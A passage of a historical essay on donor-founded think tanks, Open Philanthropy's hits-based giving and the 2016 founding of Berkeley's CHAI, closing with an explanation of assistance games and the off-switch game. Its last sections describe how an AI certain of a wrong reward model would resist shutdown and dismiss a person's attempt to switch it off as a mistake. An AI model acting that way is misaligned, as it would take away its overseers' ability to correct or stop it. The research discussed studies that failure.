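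Ford's 1973 arms-control grants come closer to a fair sample, because the foundation chose the centers before anyone could know how they would turn out. At least four of the five still exist under some name. That is encouraging, but Ford had picked some of the most secure universities in the world and later gave at least two of them endowments. It did not fund a comparable group of centers at weaker universities, or without endowments, to judge the result against.

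## Think tanks started by donors, and the lessons Open Philanthropy drew, 1981 to 2017

In 1981 the Field Foundation of New York paid for the start of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a Washington think tank that analyzes how federal budgets and taxes affect people on low incomes. The foundation was much smaller than Ford and spent its last money in the late 1980s. Decades later Open Philanthropy hired Suzanne Kahn to write a history of CBPP's founding. It also hired the historian Benjamin Soskis to write a history of the founding of the Center for Global Development (CGD), which studies how rich countries' policies affect the global poor. Karnofsky published his conclusions about CGD in June 2016, two months before the CHAI grant.

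### Dick Boone picks a budget analyst

Dick Boone, director of the Field Foundation, had helped run President Johnson's War on Poverty in the 1960s. According to Kahn's *The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities*, the foundation found the center's leader before anyone had thought of the center. Three days after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election, the president of Field's board called Bob Greenstein, who ran the federal food and nutrition agency and was about to lose his job, and offered him a grant to defend food programs from outside the government. Greenstein began in January 1981 with two staff. When Reagan's budget director issued a preview of the coming cuts, Greenstein wrote short analyses overnight for Bob Dole, a Republican senator. As Greenstein remembers it, Dole then got half of the proposed food stamp cuts removed.

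Congress still passed very large cuts that year, and Boone held meetings to ask why the opposition had been so weak. The participants decided that antipoverty groups did not understand the budget process and could not answer the administration's figures in time. Boone's associate Rob Stein wrote a report calling for a new organization that could do both, and he and Boone never considered anyone but Greenstein to run it. Demos' *Remembering Richard Boone*, a tribute from outside Open Philanthropy, also credits Boone with the idea and with recruiting Greenstein.

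Field gave $175,000 for the first year and $150,000 for the second, and Boone warned that the next grant would be "substantially lower". He introduced Greenstein to other foundations, eventually including Ford, which wanted to see the center prove itself first. By the mid-1980s CBPP had a budget of more than $500,000, so it could keep operating when Field closed.

Boone let Greenstein decide almost everything, including whether to start a new organization or join an existing one. But Boone also sat on CBPP's board, and about eighteen months after the founding he offered a little extra money if it would start working on taxes. Around the same time, a congressional staffer asked Greenstein to testify about taxes. CBPP became the leading advocate for expanding the Earned Income Tax Credit, which adds to the incomes of low-paid workers. A second study by Kahn, as Open Philanthropy later summarized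 it, found that CBPP was probably an important cause of some states' own versions of the credit. One of the center's main achievements therefore began partly with a funder's suggestion.

### Ed Scott looks for a leader

Ed Scott had made a fortune in software and knew almost nobody in international development. Soskis's *The Founding of the Center for Global Development* traces Scott's interest to a television documentary about Nicaragua's debt he saw in 2000. His first idea was to fly former presidents around the world to lobby for debt relief. The idea of a think tank came up at a meeting in Washington in the summer of 2001, where Gene Sperling, formerly President Clinton's chief economic adviser, told Scott that the White House never had anyone to ask for credible information on development.

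Sperling introduced Scott to Tim Geithner, a former Treasury official, who listed possible leaders and sent Scott to Fred Bergsten, the director of the Institute for International Economics. Scott recalls that Bergsten and an old friend from Oxford, within an hour of each other, both recommended Nancy Birdsall, an economist who had held senior posts at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. In Birdsall's slightly different account, Bergsten first proposed her as an author for a book on debt relief that Scott was funding as a first step. Like Field, Scott saw the future director work on a smaller project first. When the first draft of the book arrived, he asked for a section on what to do next.

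In November 2001 Scott pledged $25 million. Bergsten's institute received $5 million of it to house and support the new center in its first months. The other $20 million went to CGD itself over five years. Scott paid it quarterly as the center needed it, up to $5 million a year. Birdsall had suggested putting the center inside the Carnegie Endowment, where she worked, and Bergsten considered taking it in permanently. Scott wanted it to be independent, partly because an institution with an established board would have left him little to do. He became chairman of CGD's board.

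Scott insisted that the center not become "a sandbox for economists", but he left most decisions to Birdsall. Ruth Levine, an early recruit, told Soskis that Scott would call an idea stupid and then tell the staff to go ahead if they wanted to. The size of the pledge also helped Birdsall hire. Todd Moss, a senior fellow at CGD, pointed out that people don't leave a good job at the World Bank for an employer that might not be able to pay them in two years.

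Other foundations gave $10 million in the first three years, and the total had reached $24 million by 2006. As their money came in, Scott and Birdsall agreed several times to slow his payments. About $3.5 million of the pledge was still unspent in December 2015, so a five-year commitment had lasted fourteen years. Birdsall concluded that a reliable promise reassured staff and other donors as much as cash in the bank did, and that it gave her colleagues a reason to raise money elsewhere and save Scott's for later.

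The later donors affected what CGD studied. Global health was not among its first main topics, but Levine wanted to work on it, and Birdsall agreed if Levine could find the money. The Gates Foundation, which then worked almost entirely on global health, paid for Levine's early projects and gave the center $10 million in 2006. By early 2016 only about 23 percent of CGD's budget was unrestricted, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Global Development*. CGD also told Open Philanthropy that it would not want more than $2 million a year from any one donor.

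### What Karnofsky concluded

Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *History of Philanthropy Case Study* that CGD appeared to be a funder-initiated startup, because Scott had driven the original concept and recruited Birdsall. He noted that in both cases a funder had used a wide personal network to find a strong leader, committed flexible money at the start and then trusted the leader with a lot of autonomy. He listed three possible reasons for CGD's exceptional success, which were good timing, the distinctive vision Birdsall eventually developed, and a generous commitment with few conditions. He thought Scott had achieved an unusually large impact by backing a new organization for many years.

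These explanations are hard to separate. An older think tank on the same subject, the Overseas Development Council, had closed at the end of 2000 after Ford stopped supporting it. Less than a year later, the attacks of September 11 made poor and unstable countries a political priority in Washington, and the government and private foundations began spending much more on development. One of the Council's former researchers suggested to Soskis that it might have recovered if it had lasted until then, but Bergsten thought it had deteriorated too far. The Council had also offered its presidency to Birdsall, who turned it down. A donor who offers $20 million can attract a leader whom a failing organization can't, so some of the credit given to Birdsall may belong to the money, or vice versa.

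CBPP, however, did very well on two small annual grants. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy Case Study* on CBPP notes this, and in it Karnofsky doubted that grants of that size, even adjusted for inflation, could have a similar effect today. He may be right, but the two cases still suggest different amounts of founding money for a center.

The claim of outsized impact relied on a review that Open Philanthropy did before it gave CGD $3 million in February 2016. Its staff examined four successes from CGD's own list and one more recent project. The clearest gain was in Nigeria, where CGD had helped arrange a deal that cut the country's debt by $30 billion. The staff thought the deal would probably not have happened then without CGD. Assuming that relief would otherwise have come five years later, they guessed that the deal was worth something like a billion dollars to Nigeria. In 2008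 CGD had also helped persuade the US government to let Japan re-export stockpiled rice during a price spike. That may have saved consumers about a billion dollars, at a proportional cost to rice producers. The staff could not say how much good the other three projects had done.

They concluded that one or two projects had probably produced a few billion dollars of value for people in poor countries. CGD had spent about $150 million in fifteen years, so they estimated that it had produced at least ten times as much value as it cost. They called this "more of a rough lower bound than an accurate estimate", but even that seems generous. If the Nigerian deal were the only real success, and worth exactly $1 billion, the ratio would be less than seven. The estimate also covers all of CGD's spending, and Scott's pledge was only about a sixth of that.

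### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky had already published the theory behind such bets in April 2016, in an Open Philanthropy essay on what he called hits-based giving. He argued that a donor who wants to do as much good as possible should look at expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a few enormous successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does, the donor should accept many failures and sometimes fund work that is more than 90 percent likely to fail.

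In an example with invented numbers, a donor has $50 million, which a proven charity would turn into $100 million worth of good. The donor instead starts ten research centers at $5 million each. Nine achieve nothing and the tenth does $200 million worth of good, twice what the charity would have done. But the comparison depends heavily on the odds. If each center has only one chance in twenty of being the big success, the expected return falls to $100 million, the same as the charity's. At one chance in forty, it falls to $50 million, and the charity is the better choice.

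The donor could not easily learn the true odds from experience. If each center has a one in ten chance of success, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten fail. If each has a one in forty chance, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and the donor may then believe that the method works.

Karnofsky argued for betting on people because evidence is scarce. Finding out whether an idea works usually takes a lot of money, so a donor who demands strong evidence will end up funding ideas that others have already explored. The alternative is to rely on the judgment of someone who knows the subject far better than the donor. Karnofsky therefore preferred to support strong leaders with few or no strings attached, rather than pay unremarkable people to carry out plans the donor liked. He also wanted few people involved in each decision, because a plan that has to satisfy everyone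 will probably be reasonable but is unlikely to be extraordinary. Stein had told Kahn much the same about founding CBPP, saying that the main question for him was "Who is the horse that you are betting on?"

It is easier to identify the right leader in hindsight, though Greenstein did have a record that Field had seen for itself. Soskis admits that it is "a bit tautological" to call Birdsall perfectly suited to CGD's mission, since she played a key part in formulating it. Donors also tend to find leaders among people they know. Karnofsky acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's staff were friends with many potential advisers and grantees, and that this made an intellectual echo chamber more likely. He accepted the risk because he thought the organization could miss some of its best grants if it excluded friends' ideas. His precautions included disclosing such ties to decision-makers and consulting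 colleagues who did not share them. These steps may catch a bad grant to a friend, but they do little to help staff find good candidates none of them has met.

Funding a center because of one person also leaves open what happens when that person leaves. When Open Philanthropy made the CHAI grant, neither CBPP nor CGD had yet had to replace its founding director. Greenstein was still running CBPP when Kahn wrote, 35 years after he started it. Birdsall led CGD until January 2017, when Masood Ahmed, who came from the International Monetary Fund, succeeded her, and CGD survived the change.

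### New academic centers

Both think tanks were freestanding institutes, but the AI center that Open Philanthropy was discussing in 2016 would belong to a university. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, by Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser (2017), is a better guide to that kind of center. It examines how donors built up young fields, and Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of AI. He found that most of the obvious methods, including workshops, fellowships, professorships and centers, had been tried and "often work". The study came out a year after the CHAI grant but before CSET was founded.

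Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the Hastings Center, the field's first major institute, and in 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown, where CSET was later founded. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars. Its early recruits wrote two of the field's most influential texts, the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Muehlhauser thinks that $10 million to $20 million from donors and other early funders probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics.

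He adds that the funders got lucky. The American Medical Association had largely stopped giving authoritative guidance on ethics, so when courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, they turned to the bioethicists. According to a history by Robert Baker that Muehlhauser quotes at length, medical societies in Britain and the Netherlands kept their authority, and bioethicists there had less influence. CGD was similarly lucky in 2001, when Washington suddenly wanted advice on development.

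Muehlhauser's other university example is law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions. Henry Manne, a law professor, started the first center for it at a law school. In the 1980s the conservative John M. Olin Foundation paid for programs and centers at elite universities, and other schools felt pressure to keep up. Conservative donors had also funded regional public-interest law firms, but these achieved little, partly because they depended on local businessmen who dropped their free-market principles when it suited them. A critical report in 1980 persuaded many of the donors to change their approach.

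Muehlhauser relies here on the political scientist Steven Teles, who concluded that successful political donors practice "spread betting combined with feedback and learning". That fits hits-based giving as a whole better than it fits a very large founding grant to one center. But Teles also found that these donors trusted their own judgment of individuals more than they trusted formal measurements, an approach Karnofsky recommended.

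Muehlhauser wrote "often" without giving a success rate, and he did not count the centers that closed. He did include two fields that barely grew although donors kept them going for decades: cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Their advocates had sought public support before doing much technical work and had antagonized scientists in the closest established fields, although Muehlhauser allows that the ideas may simply have been infeasible. He studied every field except bioethics quickly and warned that those accounts were more likely to be wrong.

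### Two successes and no matched failures

The cases that Kahn and Soskis studied were slanted toward success. Open Philanthropy chose CBPP partly because it "appeared to be a successful institution" that funders had been central to establishing. Of the nine case studies that Open Philanthropy lists as commissioned directly from outside researchers, two are about the founding of a think tank, and both think tanks flourished. Its earlier reading also favored successes. Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories* discusses a casebook of foundations' achievements. Few of the strategies in the book struck Karnofsky as especially clever or crucial, and he came away with the intuition that a funder's most important choice is the sector. By 2016, two more successes had led him to put much more weight on the choice of leader.

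An obvious failure to compare with CGD is the Wolfensohn Center for Development, which the Brookings Institution, also in Washington, opened in 2005 and closed in 2010. If that center also had a respected leader and flexible money, those two things are not enough for success. Soskis mentions the center only briefly, and quotes Moss's view that CGD's success reflected "a very particular thing about Ed at that particular time meeting Nancy". Moss may well be right, but another donor could hardly copy those circumstances.

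In a footnote to his essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky granted that his historical examples might suffer from survivorship bias, the error of studying only what lasted. He answered that they did not come from a huge pool, because each donor would probably have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the same issue. This argument doesn't do much to rule out the bias, since a donor may have made dozens of failed grants for every famous one. It is even weaker for Scott, who was so little known in development in 2001 that Bergsten was slow to meet him.

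A better defense of the case studies is that they were meant to show how a think tank is founded. Soskis says that his is not a formal evaluation of CGD's impact, and he credits luck and other people with much of what admirers had attributed to Scott. A donor about to start a center can still learn from how Scott scheduled his payments and why recruits trusted the pledge. One well-documented success also shows that a donor can start a good think tank. But a donor who practices hits-based giving also needs to know the odds, because starting a center may be worthwhile at one chance in ten but not at one in forty. A sympathetic forum post, *How many hits does hits based giving get*, proposed a study to estimate those odds.

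Open Philanthropy did not wait for such a study. In June 2017 Karnofsky told an audience in San Francisco that hits-based giving was a consistent theme of all its work, according to a transcript from Open Philanthropy (2017). The grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, still follows the approach, somewhat more cautiously. Its *Hits-Based Giving*, from November 2025, says the grantmaker's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. It also describes disappointments, such as research on using genetically altered mosquitoes against malaria, which has not yet saved any lives. None of its examples, good or bad, is a research center the grantmaker helped create.

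## From the first AI-risk donors to the founding of CHAI, 2012 to 2016

Several donors funded work on AI risk before Open Philanthropy did. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was a major donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that does mathematical research on how to keep very capable AI safe. He also helped found a research center at the University of Cambridge. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants, one of which went to Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy's staff followed both donors' efforts closely, and by the spring of 2016 they had a fairly definite idea of what was still missing.

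### Tallinn and the Cambridge center

Tallinn met the philosopher Huw Price in 2011, when they happened to share a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen. The Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* traces Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) to their conversation. They founded the center with Martin Rees, a Cambridge astrophysicist and the author of *Our Final Century?* (CSER, 2021). EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* dates the founding to 2012. The center studies engineered viruses and climate change as well as AI.

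CSER fits the definition of a funder-initiated center because a donor, Tallinn, helped plan it before it existed. But his part was quite different from that of Ed Scott, who pledged $25 million at the start of the Center for Global Development. In an early statement, reprinted in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, the Cambridge founders say they are still working on a prospectus and welcome "inquiries and offers of support". That suggests they had a wealthy co-founder but not yet the money for a full center.

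CSER grew slowly at first. Russell, who sat on its advisory board, said in February 2014 that its efforts were still at an early stage. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) summarizes what he told Alexander Berger, then an analyst at GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who advised Open Philanthropy on AI. Russell said that some of his colleagues did not think long-term risk was a serious subject, and that others took any mention of it as an attack on their field. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the problem.

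Russell suggested bringing about a dozen researchers together for a week or two to create a framework. They would probably need a few years to publish it and get useful results. After that, they might persuade a government agency to pay for a full research program. He named the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and thought neither was likely to pay before the framework existed. GiveWell's summary doesn't mention a new center at Berkeley or anywhere else.

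### Musk's gift and the grants competition

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit. In January 2015, when volunteers still ran FLI, it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation of AI risk when its staff heard about the conference, and some of them attended. Musk announced his $10 million gift to FLI soon afterwards.

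FLI distributed the money through an open competition, with about $6 million for the first round. About 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round applications and thought FLI would have to turn down some good ones, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 in August 2015. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and now leads the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. FLI ended up funding 37 projects. Russell received $342,727 to work on AI systems that learn what people want by observing them (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*).

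Open Philanthropy described the competition as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. It was pleased with the result overall but found several faults. Musk's money had to be paid out in equal amounts over three years, which made shorter projects hard to fund. FLI also told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small sums were part of the reason. It also thought the withdrawals might help explain why the winning projects included relatively little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

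Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the grant more fully. Daniel Dewey, by then its program officer for AI risk, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly. Many of the projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than the expected cost of one graduate student. The staff had also become more worried about researchers who described their existing work as safety research to get a grant. Simon Flexner had warned the Rockefeller trustees about much the same thing in 1934.

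Dewey had helped FLI run the competition, so he was partly assessing his own work, and he said he had little confidence in his judgments of individual projects. The update came out seven months after the CHAI grant, so it can't have been a reason for the grant. But Open Philanthropy already knew in 2015 that the FLI grants were small. A professor with $60,000 a year can put a student on a safety problem for a while, but will probably return to other work when the money ends.

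The competition had a category for new centers, but FLI wanted those centers to study AI policy and forecasting, so a computer scientist could not have applied to open one for technical research. One of the winners was a joint Oxford and Cambridge center on AI policy.

### What Open Philanthropy thought was missing

Open Philanthropy announced in May 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. In the announcement, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative" AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that someone would develop it within 20 years. Berger and Oehlsen recall that this estimate felt very bold at the time.

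Karnofsky had long considered the subject important and neglected but doubted that anyone could do useful work on it so early. If transformative AI was a century away, researchers would probably build it with methods nobody had yet invented, and safety work on the systems of 2016 would be wasted. He changed his mind partly because of the 20-year estimate, which made it seem more likely that current methods would still matter. He had also talked to more researchers about specific technical problems and had come to think that many were worth working on regardless of when transformative AI arrived.

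Karnofsky's longer post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, laid out the gaps that a donor might fill. He wrote that the few organizations working on AI risk had little overlap with people experienced in mainstream AI research, and that mainstream researchers had little professional incentive to take up the subject. He also wanted more institutions with policy expertise to think about how governments should respond to transformative AI, and Open Philanthropy eventually funded one, CSET. There was also no longer another large private donor, since Musk was now giving his time and a good deal of his money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company.

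Karnofsky thought a donor could easily do harm by pushing a line of research without the support of leading AI researchers, because other scientists might then take the whole subject less seriously. His staff therefore asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, and 25 had agreed by the time he wrote. Most of them had not thought much about the risks but seemed generally sympathetic to Open Philanthropy's plans, and fewer were strongly skeptical than he had expected. They were probably more sympathetic than the field as a whole, though, because a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be highly skeptical had declined to talk.

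This made a respected insider very valuable to Open Philanthropy, but it did not settle how to fund the work. Karnofsky listed academic centers as one option for technical research, along with more competitions, workshops and grants to individuals. He gave what is probably the best argument for a center two years later, in the podcast interview *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He argued that professors rarely move into a neglected subject because they already have a specialty, and students rarely choose it because no professor teaches it. A donor can change this by paying for professors, students and conferences at the same time. Karnofsky said geriatrics had grown this way, and he wanted the same for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

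### The founding grant

The grant came less than four months after the announcement. Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) reported it on August 29 in a two-sentence notice that referred readers to the donor's website. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. The total was more than three-quarters of what FLI's competition had distributed among 37 projects, and the annual amount was about eighteen times what a typical FLI project received per year.

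Seven other professors joined Russell as co-investigators and collaborators. The computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley. The other four, half of the founding group, worked elsewhere, with Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. In the 2014 conversation, Russell had suggested Selman as one of four people for GiveWell to talk to.

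The planned research was almost entirely about human values. One topic was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out a person's goals by watching what the person does. Another was how a machine should pursue a goal that contains a vague word such as "health". Others were what to do about people's inconsistency, and how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Russell told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted to find out how to design AI systems "so that you are guaranteed to be happy with the outcomes". He compared the difficulty to that of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and did not mean his food, according to Khan (2016), in *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*

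This agenda looks like Russell's own. Karnofsky's list of promising technical problems from that May began with machines that learn values, but it also included systems that people can inspect and understand, systems that keep working when conditions change, and mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification. None of the last three appears among CHAI's planned topics. Those topics were tentative, but a donor who wanted to dictate the research would presumably have asked for more of its own topics.

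Open Philanthropy said a center would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it, and would let people already in the field give it more time. A well-funded center at a major university would also help establish safety as a normal part of AI research. The staff also had the impression, from Muehlhauser's unfinished study, that donors who successfully built new fields had very often paid for new academic centers. This is weak evidence for funding one, because donors who failed to build a field may have paid for centers just as often.

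The case for Russell himself was stronger. He was a senior professor who communicated well and was respected throughout the field. He was also worried about advanced AI, "particularly the specific risks we are most focused on", as Open Philanthropy put it. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else at his level who combined that standing and that concern so well. An NSF official had also contacted him, partly because of an open letter on AI safety that FLI had organized, and Russell argued that one of the agency's calls for proposals should include language similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy concluded in 2017 that academics like him might have more influence over government funding than it had expected.

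Open Philanthropy chose Russell very differently from how FLI had chosen its grantees. Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that Open Philanthropy would not have joined the FLI competition if its own nontechnical staff had been selecting the projects. Its published account of how it chose the much larger CHAI grant is two sentences long and mentions no panel or competing proposals, though it had technical advisers and may well have consulted them. A competition might have turned up an equally good candidate whom the staff had never met. It might also have produced another set of small projects, which would have fit Karnofsky's view of giving less well than a bet on one person.

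### The budget and the forecast

At the time of the grant, Russell had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. The Leverhulme money was spread over ten years, at $150,000 a year. He estimated that a fully funded center would spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Most of the existing money was already committed, and he did not plan to announce a center without substantially more funding.

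Spread evenly over five years, the founding grant would pay for between 56 and 74 percent of CHAI's first-year budget and about 16 percent of the budget Russell eventually had in mind. Open Philanthropy thought long-term support would help him recruit, and five years is about as long as a doctoral student needs. But for CHAI to grow, Russell would have to find other donors or ask Open Philanthropy for more.

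Open Philanthropy had begun attaching numerical predictions to its grants so that it could later check its judgment. For CHAI it recorded a "50% chance" that in two years the center would be "spending at least $2 million a year" and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider it to have "a reasonably good reputation in the field". The forecast required both outcomes, which were surely related, since a good reputation helps a center raise money. If they had been unrelated and equally likely, each would have needed a probability of about 71 percent.

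Even odds were a fairly confident forecast for a grantmaker willing to fund work with a 90 percent chance of failure. But the forecast was only about whether CHAI would become a respectable center of a certain size, and such a center might still do nothing to make advanced AI safer. Open Philanthropy knew its measure was indirect. In Effective Altruism's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk on the grantmaker's strategy, Dewey said it was "not a sure thing" that growing the field was the right approach, but that the staff could at least measure growth.

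Open Philanthropy could also affect whether its forecast came true. To spend $2 million a year, CHAI would need about $900,000 a year beyond an even share of the founding grant, and Open Philanthropy could supply that with another grant. Open Philanthropy's own advisers would judge CHAI's reputation. The forecast was a reasonable way for the staff to check their expectations, but a good result would not be an independent evaluation of CHAI.

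### Who initiated CHAI

Open Philanthropy says it began seriously discussing a center with Russell after it had made AI risk a priority, but its account doesn't make clear who first suggested one. Russell's public statement at the launch doesn't settle this either. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) reports that he told FLI he was "thrilled to have the opportunity to launch a serious attack" on the problem and hoped to find excellent students. FLI was not a neutral outlet, since Russell sat on its scientific advisory board and it had funded some of his earlier work, but it had no obvious reason to hide who had the idea.

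The sequence of events suggests that the idea for the center came from the donor. In 2014 Russell wanted a retreat followed by government money. In May 2016 Karnofsky named academic centers as something Open Philanthropy might fund, and by the end of August Berkeley had one. Russell may have wanted a center all along and not mentioned it to GiveWell because he saw no prospect of funding it, like the professor who never wrote up the plan for a meta-research group. Even so, the donor's interest would have mattered because it made the idea worth proposing.

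Russell's application to the NSF suggests the opposite. He asked for roughly $700,000 to $1 million a year, compared with about $1.1 million a year from the founding grant. Applying was also the last step of the plan he had described in 2014, so he was evidently trying to build a large program with or without a philanthropist's money. Open Philanthropy does not say when he began the application. If he began it before the talks about a center, the donor mostly gave him a faster way to do what he already intended.

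On balance, CHAI belongs with the centers that a donor and a leader planned together. Open Philanthropy did not passively fund a finished proposal, since nothing suggests that Russell brought one. Nor did it design an organization and then look for someone to run it, as Scott did, since its staff had known Russell's views for more than two years. Open Philanthropy probably determined when the center opened, and perhaps that the work would take the form of a center, while Russell seems to have determined what it would study.

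## What CHAI researched and whom it trained, 2016 to 2026

Russell had settled on CHAI's main subject before Open Philanthropy paid for the center. According to the *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), he and Anca Dragan taught a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in the spring of 2016. Two months before the center launched, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presented the model on which CHAI based much of its later theory. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was then a doctoral student under Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel.

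### Assistance games

AI designers have traditionally given a machine a fixed goal and let it work out how to achieve that goal. Russell calls this the standard model and thinks it becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, because people often state their goals badly. For example, if a cleaning robot earns a reward for every piece of dirt it picks up, its best strategy is to keep dumping the same dirt and picking it up again.

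Inverse reinforcement learning removes the need to state a goal, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in it. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself instead of learning that the person wants it. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than one who slows down, explains the steps and shows it where the spare coffee is.

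"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) proposed a game between a person and a machine, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows this at the start. The machine assigns a probability to each goal the person might have and updates the probabilities as it watches the person act. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behavior.

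In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make only two items. The robot can then make 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer a preference for paperclips but not how slight it was, so it would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot interprets this as near indifference, it will make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.04 on the first turn and gains 3.2 on the second.

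### The off-switch game

Later in 2016 the same four researchers applied the idea to shutdown. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

In their game, the machine is considering an action worth U to the person. The machine does not know U, which is negative if the action would do harm. The machine can act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the plan and letting the person allow it or press the off switch.

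A person who knows U and never makes mistakes will allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if U is negative, so deferring yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Before it knows what the person will do, the machine can expect E[max(U, 0)] from deferring, where E is the average over everything the machine considers possible. If it doesn't defer, it has to choose between acting and switching off using only the average of U, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0).

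Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least as large as E[U] and at least as large as 0, which gives the result:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. The person's decision gives the machine free information, which can't make a rational decision worse.

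Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 - 4 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring yields 6 on average, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

Real people make mistakes. If the person errs at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields 6(1 - e) - 4e, or 6 - 10e. This is more than the 2 from acting without deferring only if e is below 0.4. Acting without deferring would be wrong 40 percent of the time, so the machine should defer to anyone who errs less often than that. A machine that was 95 percent sure the action was good would defer only to a person who erred less than 5 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes the right behavior, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

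They modeled human error more realistically, with people making fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and assumed that the machine's beliefs followed a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argued that neither assumption was typically realistic. It derived the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied people with limited reasoning ability and confirmed that a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person values.

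### When the machine's model is wrong

The machine's uncertainty about U protects the person only if it includes U's true value. Suppose a bug makes the machine certain that U is +10 when it is really -10. The machine expects 10 from acting and 10(1 - e) from deferring, so it will act if there is any chance of human error. When the person reaches for the switch, the machine will treat this as a mistake.

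Ryan Carey, whose research MIRI supported, made this objection within a year in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). The paper works through a series of small games in which a programming error reverses a sign in the machine's reward function 10 percent of the time. In half of those cases, the faulty machine does something that makes the person lose 50, whatever the person orders. The average loss is 2.5, more than the 2 the person can gain at best. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

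Carey also tried some obvious repairs. If programmers force the machine to shut down when told to, the person can expect to gain 0.9, but this fails if the machine can avoid situations where the person can press the switch. If programmers give the machine a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when working properly. Carey concluded that the CHAI theorems were "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and that a safe design should depend on one small piece of verified code rather than on all of the machine's beliefs being right.

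CHAI conceded most of this. Russell wrote in 2020 that the off-switch paper does not fully solve the problem, because a machine with the wrong starting beliefs may become certain of something false and resist shutdown. He argued that the paper had still "taken a bite out of" the problem and made it easier to discuss which assumptions hold. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions by Andrew Critch of CHAI and David Krueger, also cites Carey's result.

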